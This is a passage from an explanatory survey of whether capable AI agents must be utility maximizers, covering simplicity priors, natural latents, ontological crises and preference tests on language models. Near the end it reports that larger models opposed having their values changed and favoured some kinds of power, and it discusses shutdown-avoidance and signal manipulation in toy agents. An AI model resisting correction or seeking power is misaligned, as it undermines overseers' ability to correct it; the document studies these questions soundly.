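*K*(*U*) also depends on the programming language. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in any two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant is the same for every utility function, but it can be as large as we like, depending on the languages. For example, a language could have a one-bit command that means "the coin tosses stored in this machine". In that language, the desire to make those 1,000 presses would have one of the shortest descriptions.

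That seems like cheating, since the designer needs to know the list beforehand. But a rule against it is hard to write. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if turning a pair into its absurd or reversed counterparts never adds more than *c* bits, and they leave it to intuition how small *c* should be. They note that defining a reasonable language is an old open problem.

The choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. If some program of length ℓ predicts a system correctly, a forecaster who uses the simplicity prior over all programs will accumulate at most ℓ bits more error than that program, however long the observations continue. Changing the language changes ℓ by at most a constant. Two observers who start with different languages will therefore eventually make nearly the same predictions about a machine if they watch it for long enough.

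But some conclusions don't benefit from more observation. Observation can't distinguish a planner and a reward function from their reversed counterparts, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The margin between a goal-directed agent and a device is itself a constant, so a change of language can erase it. Forecasts about future AI rest on the prior alone, because machines that don't exist yet can't be observed, so the choice of language has its full effect on these forecasts.

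*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises a related complaint about Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. No theorem limits how much this average depends on the language used to measure simplicity. In some languages, the agent with the highest possible score repeats a single action forever, because the simplest environments punish any other action with permanently low reward.

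The language also affects which human goals look simple. In the discussion of Dutch books, one participant objected that utility theory makes moral rules seem very complicated, although many people live by them. Whether it does depends on the domain of the utility function and the words available. If outcomes are trajectories and the language has a short word for lying, "lose a point for each lie" is a short utility function. If outcomes are final states described as positions of particles, the same aim may take an enormous program or be impossible to express. To use a simplicity prior, we therefore still have to choose a vocabulary, and the most obvious candidate is the one people already use to describe outcomes.

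### Whether capable agents have simple utility functions

The participant who proposed the idea wasn't sure what argument could support it. The usual coherence arguments don't seem to be enough, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't limit how long a utility function's description can be. A function that takes a billion bits to write down satisfies them as well as one that takes ten. The participant thought it might be possible to build simplicity into the coherence arguments, but wasn't sure.

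The participant argued that knowing people's goals and beliefs probably helps more than knowing their habits when predicting what they will do in an unusual situation, if they have time to think. The participant added that people have settled on describing one another in terms of goals as well as habits and norms, which they might not have done if habits and norms predicted enough. This is a fair point about goals in the everyday sense, but, as another participant replied, it doesn't support utility functions over the everyday notion, which allows for rules and for goals about one's own goals. The proposer also thought that simple policies often describe realistic agents better.

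Humans pose another problem for the claim. They are the most familiar capable agents, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite many authors, including Yudkowsky, who argue that human values are very complex. One can answer that a utility function need only be simple compared with the behaviour it explains. A description of everything you care about might fill a library and still be far shorter than a list of what you would do in every situation. This seems the most defensible version of the claim, but it gives up much of the original promise, because we can't guess such a long description in advance.

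Programs like AlphaGo fit the claim much better. Their behaviour is complicated, but people gave them a short goal and trained them until they were good at it. That is evidence about a training process, and it may not carry over to a system trained on many different tasks at once. One participant compared an untrained mind to a rocky mountain that consistent incentives wear smooth in places. On this picture, we should expect an agent to behave like a maximizer where training has rewarded it for doing so, and much less elsewhere. The participant allowed that this expectation would change if simple drives, once established, tended to spread through a network.

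Even if the claim is true, we can't use it to predict which simple goals to expect. In the CoinRun game, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both short. Simplicity also doesn't clearly favour survival. In Turner's pixel world, an agent that stays alive can produce 10^196 observation histories, and one that dies can produce only one. Naming one of those 10^196 histories takes about 651 bits. Suppose that every program of the form "produce this particular history" begins with the same 20 bits and then names the history. Each program has a weight of about 2^(−671), so all 10^196 of them together weigh about 2^(−20). If "die at once" also takes 20 bits, that single goal weighs as much as all the others combined, and odds of 10^196 to 1 in favour of survival become even. Other short goals, such as keeping the image white, would raise the odds of survival again, by an amount that depends on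 how many there are and how briefly the chosen language can express them.

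## Coherence judged in a natural vocabulary

The third restriction admits only outcomes we can describe at a suitable level of detail, using terms that divide the world well. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known argument for some restriction of this kind, although he was thinking about people, not forecasts.

### Lewis on what someone can want

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis asked what makes it true that a person has one set of beliefs and desires rather than another. Part of the answer is that the attitudes should make sense of what she does, given her evidence. Lewis showed that this requirement alone rules out almost no set of beliefs and desires.

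Suppose Ann eats an apple. We might say that she is 90% sure the apple is wholesome, which she values at 10, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is poisoned, which she values at −50. Eating it is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 to her, and leaving it is worth 0. But we could also swap the numbers, so that she is 90% sure the apple is poisoned, which she values at 10, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is wholesome, which she values at −50. Eating it is still worth 4, so this account fits what she did equally well. Only the second account predicts that she will refuse the apple if someone assures her it is safe, but if she eats it anyway, we can swap the numbers again among the possibilities that remain.

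Lewis stated this generally by grouping together all the possible worlds in which Ann has the same evidence and behaves in the same way. How well a set of attitudes fits her behaviour depends only on two totals for each group. One is the sum of her degrees of belief in the worlds, and the other is the sum of those degrees after each is multiplied by the value she gives that world. Swapping these pairs of belief and value among the worlds in a group therefore doesn't change the fit.

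Lewis proposed that, when we interpret what people want, we presume their desires have natural contents. For example, we presume that someone wants a long life, rather than a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case a life lasting an even number of weeks. He thought that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that others are less natural the more complicated their definitions in terms of those few.

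Broome's justifiers limit what a person may reasonably care about, whereas Lewis's presumption limits what an interpreter may attribute to her. Lewis's presumption doesn't require her to ignore distinctions that matter to her, so it avoids the objection that consistency alone gives her no reason to do so. But it does little to help choose a level of detail. A definition of "house" in terms of mass and charge would be enormously long, while one particle's exact position is easy to state. People want houses, so a useful restriction has to favour middle-sized things.

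### Outcomes that some optimizer could care about

A commenter on Ngo's essay about coherent behaviour proposed using the processes that produce agents to decide how finely to distinguish outcomes. Designers, training and natural selection all tend to correct behaviour that counts as a loss by their standards, so we could treat two trajectories as the same outcome unless some optimizing process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them.

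Robot builders are unlikely to care which random list of jerks a robot follows, so all such lists count as the same outcome. A utility function over these outcomes can't rank the twitching robot's own list above the others, and Shah's construction therefore fails.

The proposal excludes less than this suggests. Designers notice breakdowns, so "twitched for twenty minutes and then broke down" is still a separate outcome, and a utility function can rank it first. They also notice when a traveller spends $150 to get back to where he started, so his circular itinerary is a separate outcome too, and he can still count as a maximizer. Our only reason to expect him to stop is that someone will correct him, which is a claim about designers and training.

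The definition also needs to be revised. If the robot counts as an optimizing process, its own list is a separate outcome after all. A designer may also overlook a difference of a tenth of a degree but notice one of ten degrees, so the criterion "nobody is likely to distinguish them" doesn't sort trajectories into separate groups.

Ngo replied that once we argue from facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't add much. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky's claim concerned agents that have been under strong pressure to perform well, and that on this reading it isn't empty. Yudkowsky assigned a 75% probability to any AI powerful enough to matter to humanity's survival having been under such pressure.

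### Utility as description length

Wentworth approached the problem using the idea that optimizing something makes it easier to describe. For example, a builder starts with lumber in any of countless arrangements and turns it into a house. This shortens the description of the site in a code that gives houses short descriptions and scattered lumber long ones.

Efficient codes use short descriptions for probable things. Morse code, for instance, has a single dot for the common letter E and four symbols for the rare Q. If a model gives state *x* the probability *q*(*x*), the best code for that model uses −log₂ *q*(*x*) bits to describe *x*. Let *p*(*x* | *a*) be the probability of final state *x* if the agent does *a*. The expected length of the description is

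*L*(*a*) = −Σ *p*(*x* | *a*)·log₂ *q*(*x*).

If we define *u*(*x*) as log₂ *q*(*x*), the act with the shortest expected description is also the act with the highest expected utility. To go in the other direction, start with any utility function *u* on a finite set of states, choose any positive number α, and let

*q*(*x*) = 2^(α*u*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of 2^(α*u*(*x*)) over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the formula for *L* gives

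*L*(*a*) = log₂ *Z* − α × (expected utility of *a*).

The agent can't affect *Z*, so maximizing expected utility again minimizes the expected length.

For example, if the lamp machine's final states have utilities of 0 for dark, 1 for red and 2 for green, and α = 1, then the model gives them probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and their descriptions take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. An even chance of dark or green has an expected description length of 1.81 bits, the same as red for certain, and both have an expected utility of 1.

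The expected length is the sum of two quantities. One is the entropy of the final state, which measures how unpredictable it is. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual probabilities are from the model's. The even chance of dark or green has 1 bit of entropy and 0.81 bits of divergence, while red for certain has no entropy and 1.81 bits of divergence. We can therefore think of a utility maximizer as making the world predictable and making it resemble a particular model. (If utility has no upper limit, as with a count of paperclips, *Z* may be infinite. Wentworth then measures lengths relative to a reference state.)

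Every utility function on a finite set corresponds to some code, so this translation excludes nothing until someone fixes the code.

### A code for the boulder

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* used the translation to argue that anything can count as an optimizer, because one can choose a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever effects a system has on some distant region.

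Suppose a boulder rolls into a lake, and a century later the silt on the lake bed lies in one of 1,024 possible arrangements, number 612. A code that treats all the arrangements alike uses 10 bits for each, but another code uses 1 bit for number 612 and about 11 bits for each of the others. Under the second code, the boulder has reduced the expected length of the lake bed's description from about 11 bits to 1, so it counts as having steered the silt toward arrangement 612. Limiting utility to final states doesn't help, because the arrangement of the silt is a final state. The commenter concludes that a system is an optimizer only relative to a code, or to a set of properties that we find interesting.

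Whether a system reliably produces the same result from different starting points also depends on our vocabulary. The builder would have produced a house wherever the lumber lay, while a boulder that started a metre to the left would have left the silt in another arrangement, and Wentworth agrees that a rock lacks this kind of robustness. But if the laws of physics are reversible, different starting states always lead to different final states, for the builder as well as the boulder. We credit the builder with a single result because we call all those slightly different final states "a house". We could equally invent a word for all the final states that the boulder reaches from its various starting points, and the boulder would reliably produce what the word describes.

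Another participant replied that such codes aren't really available, because the lengths of a description in two languages can't differ by more than the length of a translator between them. The participant thought that turning a moral rule into a goal about the whole history of the universe could take around 2^(10^80) bits, in which case no physical system could use a language that made such a goal short.

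That reply works for targets of that size, but naming arrangement 612 takes only 10 bits, so adding a short word for it makes our language only slightly more complicated. The first commenter likewise doubted that describing the effects of an ordinary physical system would take anywhere near 2^(10^80) bits. Even with a 100-bit translator, two languages can differ by a factor of up to 2^100 in the weight they give a utility function.

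### Effects far from the agent

Wentworth and Lorell expect coherence to restrict an agent's behaviour only at a distance from the things its goals directly concern. They compare this to the physics of electric fields. One can produce any field by arranging charges suitably, but in a vacuum, away from the charges, the field has to satisfy strict equations.

Anything, even a rock, maximizes some utility function on its own actions. An agent that cares about a distant outcome *X* has a utility function on actions too, namely

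*u*′(*a*) = expected value of *u*(*X*) if the agent does *a*.

But a utility function on actions can't always be converted into one on distant effects, because it may rank two actions with the same distant effects differently. Steering distant things is therefore a more demanding condition than optimizing one's own actions.

The vocabulary can also be based on distance. Wentworth represents the world as a network of variables, in which two parts are far apart if influences between them pass through many layers. When someone plans a party, the layers might be the states of the world at each moment until it starts. Most details are lost along the way. For example, air molecules strike your hair all day, but the only effects that reach the next room are likely to be slight changes in quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth has a theorem that distant parts of such a network interact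 only through information that the layers in between preserve almost perfectly, and he expects there to be little of this information. He then defines an agent's actions and observations as this information. This makes the agent's exact boundary less important, which is useful because a driver, for example, may think of the car as part of herself.

On this account, we can exclude the twitching robot's list without calling it silly. Probably nothing a year later and a mile away depends on the order of the robot's 3,600 jerks. Something might depend on how much charge the robot used, but every list uses about the same amount. A utility function on distant variables therefore has to rank all the lists equally.

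Wentworth derives the concept of resources from the same picture. In a strategy game, players can create, destroy and move almost anything given enough time and resources, so the distant future of the game depends mainly on a few resource counts. Agents with different distant aims will therefore compete for the same few nearby quantities. If the real world is like this, we have an argument for instrumental convergence that doesn't require counting utility functions. Turner thinks this approach is on the right track but points out that what counts as a resource depends on context, since money is useless to someone alone in Alpha Centauri.

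Wentworth also proves a limit on how strongly an agent can steer distant things, whatever it wants them to be like. He measures steering in bits of optimization, each of which halves the possibilities. If a marble could be in any of 16 slots in a box, and we tip the box so that it must be in one of 4, we have applied two bits. The number of bits an agent applies to a distant target can't exceed the number it applies to its own outputs.

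Distance alone doesn't exclude the boulder, since the silt is a century away. We could exclude it because nobody can predict which arrangement of silt a given push would produce, so no agent could choose a push for the arrangement it produces. But agents differ in what they can predict, so a cleverer one might have a larger vocabulary of distant effects. Small details also sometimes have large consequences. A virus can determine whether the party takes place, and Wentworth concedes that physical size is an imperfect guide to which interactions matter.

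Some agents might care only about things close to them. Wentworth isn't much interested in such agents, because he expects them to stay in their own part of the universe. We can reasonably limit a forecast to agents that steer distant things, but we then need a separate reason to think that capable machines will be among them.

### Whether the restriction assumes its conclusion

The commenter who recoded distant effects complains that people switch between two claims. The first, that we can represent any capable system as a utility maximizer, is true but harmless. The second, that such a system will maximize something we recognize, such as energy or money, would be alarming. If we allow only utility functions over resources people ordinarily think about, the remaining maximizers do look dangerous, but no theorem shows that a real machine's utility function will be of this kind.

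Wentworth used to answer that people will train machines to use such resources efficiently, because people care about them and can easily measure them. He still thinks so, but now prefers the argument from distance. The commenter agrees that training will affect a machine's preferences about resources, but doubts it will make the machine maximize them. A delivery robot might always choose the route that uses less fuel when two routes take equally long, yet have no fixed preference between saving fuel and arriving sooner. Such a robot wouldn't waste fuel on pointless detours, but it would have no reason to acquire all the fuel it could.

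Ordinary vocabulary also includes harmless aims. "Do what the owner asks" and "switch off at six" are as natural as "gain control of the power station". Restricting outcomes to natural ones rules out arbitrary lists of twitches, but we still can't tell which of these aims to expect. The tendency to avoid shutdown can also depend on which natural terms we choose, as it did when Turner reassigned weights to features. The lamp machine also loses this tendency if we describe the lamp only as "dark" or "lit".

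### Natural latents

The vocabulary would be less arbitrary if agents with very different models of the world had to share it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when an agent can be sure that the information in one of its own concepts is also contained in another agent's model.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They make the same predictions about two things they can observe, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different *latent* variables, which neither observes directly. Each agent's latent variable must *mediate* between the observations, meaning that once we know the latent variable, learning *X*₁ doesn't improve our prediction of *X*₂.

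Alice's latent variable Λ is *redundant* if either observation is enough to determine it, so that

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. If Λ is redundant and also mediates, it is a *natural latent*.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly satisfies both conditions. We can work it out by measuring either of two well-separated portions of the gas. Once we know the temperature, observing how the molecules move in one portion gives us almost no information about how they move in the other.

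Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if Λ is natural. If Λ is natural, both observations contain it. Bob's latent variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, so it must determine Λ. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent variable, because once we know *X*₁, learning it again tells us nothing more about *X*₂. Alice's guarantee covers this case only if *X*₁ determines Λ. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ must determine Λ as well.

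The result also holds approximately. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the majority is the same in both batches, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

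Often there is no natural latent. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on nine days out of ten. Because they sometimes disagree, any variable that each report determines on its own must be constant, and a constant can't explain why they usually agree. If we use the first station's report as the latent variable, the second station's report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If we had many stations with independent errors, we could divide them into two groups and almost certainly tell from either group whether it had rained. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same approach for a die of unknown bias, treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500.

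Later work concerns a weaker redundancy condition, which allows the latent variable to contain some randomness of its own. It requires only that, once we know one observation, the other adds no information about the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate latent of this "stochastic" kind exists, so does an approximate one of the original, "deterministic" kind. They announced a proof in 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples in which the error from the faulty step had no upper limit, but also gives evidence for the conjecture itself.

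In 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a proof that a computer can check. It shows that, for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. The faulty proof had given a factor of 9. Others soon reduced the factor of 1,771 to 96. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 1,771 guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 17.7 bits, which is useless for most purposes. A factor of 96 lowers that bound to 0.96 bits. Lorell considered the proof too ugly to write out in prose and hopes for a shorter one that explains why the result is true.

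### Whether different minds share a vocabulary

Wentworth and Lorell give some evidence that minds arrive at similar concepts. Babies can learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Researchers have found human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to represent things in similar ways. This is good evidence about people and current networks, many of which learned from human writing and pictures, but weaker evidence about a machine with different senses or very different training.

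The theorem also assumes a lot of agreement, because Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the same two observations. *Condensation and Relevance* notes that natural latents share this feature with condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat. Both theories are meant to show that if agents agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, they will also share more abstract concepts.

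The choice of observations can make strange things count as natural. Suppose someone films the twitching robot and puts copies of the film in two libraries. Either copy determines the list of the robot's jerks. Once we know what the film shows, the copies differ only in unrelated scratches. If the two copies are our observations and the list is all the film records, then the list is a natural latent, though few people would call it a natural thing to want.

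*Condensation*, an introduction to Eisenstat's theory, compares the theory's goals and methods to those of Wentworth's research. The theory organizes many concepts at once by specifying which observations each latent variable contributes to. For any set of observations, the total information in the latent variables that contribute to any of them is at least the information in the observations themselves. In a good model, the total is close to that minimum for every set.

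Suppose two photographs share one bit of information about colour, and each has one bit of random noise. A model with separate latent variables for the colour and for each photograph's noise needs two bits to describe either photograph, which is the minimum, while a model that puts all three bits into one latent variable needs three. If two models achieve the minimum for every set of observations, each concept in one model, together with the broader concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other.

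Many realistic cases don't fit the existing results well. *Research Directions in Condensation* gives the example of a picture of a tree, with one latent variable for the tree's overall shape and another for a branch. The results work best if we can infer the overall shape without looking at the branch, but sometimes we can't. In a random walk, where a quantity goes up or down by chance at each step, two people may divide the same period at different points, so that each variable in one description corresponds to several in the other. Two minds could therefore both model the world well but have concepts that match only roughly.

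Even if Alice's and Bob's concepts matched exactly, they might want different things. If Alice's concept is natural, Bob's latent variable contains enough information to determine it, but may contain much more. He can keep track of the temperature and still care about the position of a single molecule. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that can pass on only a limited amount of information to use natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that explain what the observations have in common. This is some reason to expect a machine to think in terms of natural latents, but less reason to expect its goals to be defined in those terms.

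### When the vocabulary changes

An agent that learns may replace the vocabulary in which its goals are written. Its old utility function may then assign no values to the states of its new model, a problem de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent can't plan until it has resolved the crisis, and we can't predict what it will do unless we know how it will resolve it.

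In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map that goes back. A good pair of maps lets each model imitate the other. To predict the effect of moving left in the new model, for example, we should be able to translate the agent's position into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. The models should also agree about what the agent will see. A computer program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can. The agent then values a new state *s* at

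*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*)·*U*₀(*t*),

where the sum runs over the old states *t*.

The table shows the best map de Blanc found in ten runs. The last column applies the map to a different agent, which wanted to be in the third of the four cells.

| New cell | Matching old cell | New utility for wanting the right end | New utility for wanting the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
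| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants it, as most people would expect. The agent that wanted the third cell now prefers the fourth, which is next to the right end, as the third cell used to be. But we could just as reasonably have expected it to stay in the third cell from the left. We can't tell which it will do from its original utility function alone.

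De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too long for large ones. The program also found several solutions that it couldn't improve by small changes, so the answer can depend on where the search starts.

An agent can avoid the problem if its utility depends only on what it perceives, because the possible sequences of perceptions stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signals that are supposed to inform it about the world. Turner found the strongest tendency to stay alive in agents whose utility depends on observation histories.

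He also gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region of gas at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that if the new theory makes the same predictions as the old one about two portions of the gas, and fully explains what the portions have in common, its latent variables must determine the temperature, at least approximately. The agent could then recover its goal if it can work out which part of the new model corresponds to its old concept of temperature.

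The theorem's guarantee does not cover concepts from theories whose predictions were wrong. For example, chemists once believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. If a machine built to collect phlogiston learned modern chemistry, it might start removing oxygen from the air, collect something else, or give up.

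## Tests on language models with the outcomes fixed in advance

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, so they can test it much as economists test a shopper, with a list of outcomes fixed in advance. Here, "the model prefers an outcome" means only that it picks that outcome more often.

### Ranking 500 sentences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each of 23 models which of two states the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each version ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each description.

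They then fitted a random utility model, which allows for some inconsistency. Each time an outcome comes up, its utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that *x* beats *y* is then

*P*(*x* beats *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the better outcome wins 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues chose the means and variances to fit some of the comparisons and used them to predict the rest. The predictions became steadily more accurate as the models got larger.

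Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, would have been evidence against a utility function. Three outcomes form three pairs, and two of the eight possible sets of choices between them are circular, so a model choosing at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

A model that always picked the longer sentence would also pass this test, because length ranks sentences consistently. It would probably fail two further tests. In one, the options included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. A ranking of sentences could put the sentence describing a lottery anywhere, but an expected-utility maximizer has to value the lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The other test used 20 scenarios in which a starting state, such as working hard, makes a good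 final state more or less likely. A model that values the starting states as means to an end should rank them by the final states they are likely to lead to. Larger models came closer to both patterns. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced the probabilities in the scenarios with unrealistic ones, the second pattern disappeared.

Researchers can read a model's attitude to power from its fitted utility function instead of counting possible functions. Larger models tended to give lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. Most models, whatever their size, moderately favoured other kinds of power. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed.

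### Changing the question

When a comparison was close, some models gave the same letter whichever description came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, since the models were not allowed to answer "neither". Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and for many models this makes the utility function better at predicting other choices.

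That is good evidence for their reading, but it depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the letter printed, a model that always answers "A" is a perfect maximizer, like Shah's agent that always takes the option with that label. By averaging over the orders of the options, the researchers chose to treat the letter as irrelevant.

They also changed the language, punctuation, labels and phrasing of the question for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. Answers to single moral questions can be far less stable. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study that asked models whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, killing one person to save several. The models could answer only with "Yes" or "No" and a number of deaths. The paper also tests other versions of the prompt, including one with the order reversed,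 and reports effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. It concludes that no version of the prompt is neutral.

These findings are compatible. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes depends heavily on easy comparisons. If a model always ranks a kayak above an asteroid impact, its utilities will look stable even if its choice between a kayak and a horse changes with the wording. But the hard comparisons are often the ones we want to predict. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values. They tested whether the results come from the model or from the survey's design, and found significant limitations in the surveys.

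### One ranking or several

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) specifies in advance which answers would refute a single ranking. For each pair drawn from seven moral principles, a model picks the one that would be worse to violate. The weaker standard requires a single ranking in which the model picks the higher principle in every pair at least half the time. The stricter standard raises this to at least 90% of the time.

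Even the weaker standard rules out most patterns of majority choices. Seven principles form 21 pairs, so there are 2^21, or about 2.1 million, possible patterns if we ignore ties, and only 5,040 of them correspond to a ranking. A model whose majorities were random would therefore pass about once in 416 attempts. This makes the test much more demanding than many that economists apply to shoppers' choices.

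Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models against a different standard. Suppose X beats Y and Y beats Z, each at least half the time. If the model has one ranking and the same kind of random noise affects every item, X should beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. In nearly all cases, the models fell short of this by more than chance would explain. The violations remained with the prompt and the order of the options fixed, so averaging over different questions didn't cause them.

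This doesn't by itself refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, which lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. If X, Y and Z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5, then Y beats Z 84% of the time but X beats Z only 69% of the time, although X has the highest mean. A circle of majority preferences is more serious, because under either model an outcome beats another most of the time only if its mean is higher. Chawla and colleagues give an example from dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

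They propose that a model has several rankings and uses one of them at random each time. Three equally likely rankings are enough to produce a circle:

- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so each of these preferences appears two thirds of the time. Any one ranking can include at most two of them, so under the hypothesis their frequencies can't add up to more than 2. The hypothesis therefore rules out a model that always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, since its total would be 3.

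Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied without an obvious pattern. One was enough for Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but its judgments of jokes required the equivalent of about three. Models also violated the standard when comparing city populations and isotope half-lives, where there is a right answer, so inconsistent choices are not always a sign of conflicting values.

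### From choices to actions

A single utility function still fits newer models' choices well by the measure Mazeika and colleagues used. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The options were policies, or numbers of lives saved among people of different countries, people of different religions, or different animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. Utilities this accurate can still miss a pattern in the choices they predict wrongly.

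Mazeika and colleagues tested whether such utilities predict anything besides more answers of the same kind. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is a harder test than choosing between two letters, but it still covers only what the models say they would do.

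Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models put more effort into work that could bring about outcomes they prefer. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each task, they compared the model's work for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking with its work for one from the bottom third. Other language models judged the work without seeing which outcome had been offered.

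| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Clear effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome rather than a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 |
| An appeal to make a strong effort rather than none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" rather than "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The first row alone is weak evidence against utility maximization. If an agent doesn't mind effort, it should do its best for any outcome it prefers to nothing, whether that outcome saves ten lives or a thousand. The second row is stronger evidence. Both versions promised money for a children's hospital, so a model that valued this and believed the offer should already have been writing as well as it could, and an appeal for effort shouldn't have helped. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, though they did produce worse work when winning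 would fund something harmful.

A model's choices may predict some of its actions better than others. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies choices between real tasks instead of imagined states of the world, and again finds that more capable models are more coherent. It also describes other work from 2026 that found models' revealed preferences to be only moderately coherent.

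Researchers disagree about what counts as a revealed preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' general statements with their choices in detailed scenarios, for example by rewording a choice between medical treatments. *AI Revealed Preferences* objects that this doesn't test revealed preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that stated preferences often diverge from behaviour, and counts such scenarios among the attempts to measure something closer to it. A choice in a scenario is more specific than a survey answer, but the model still doesn't have to act on it.

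### Predicting behaviour from a chosen target

Tests can also score behaviour directly, without using stated preferences. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines one such score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, and uses the example of a mouse looking for cheese.

1. Choose the decisions to explain and the target variables that utility may depend on.
2. Take a utility function on the targets. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level.
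3. Of these policies, pick the one that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is how much better it predicts than the assumption that every action is equally likely.

In symbols, if the agent chooses among *n* actions, the score for a single decision is the highest achievable average of

ln *q*(action) − ln(1/*n*),

where *q* is the probability that the policy from step 2 gives to the action taken. If we don't know the utility function, we use whichever function on the targets gives the highest score.

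Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best policy predicts this with probability 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the score measures only how well some function of the target predicts behaviour.

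A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time. No utility function on finding cheese predicts its movements better than guessing, so it scores 0. Behaviour like this counts against the hypothesis. But if we choose the mouse's final position as the target, the same mouse scores 0.69.

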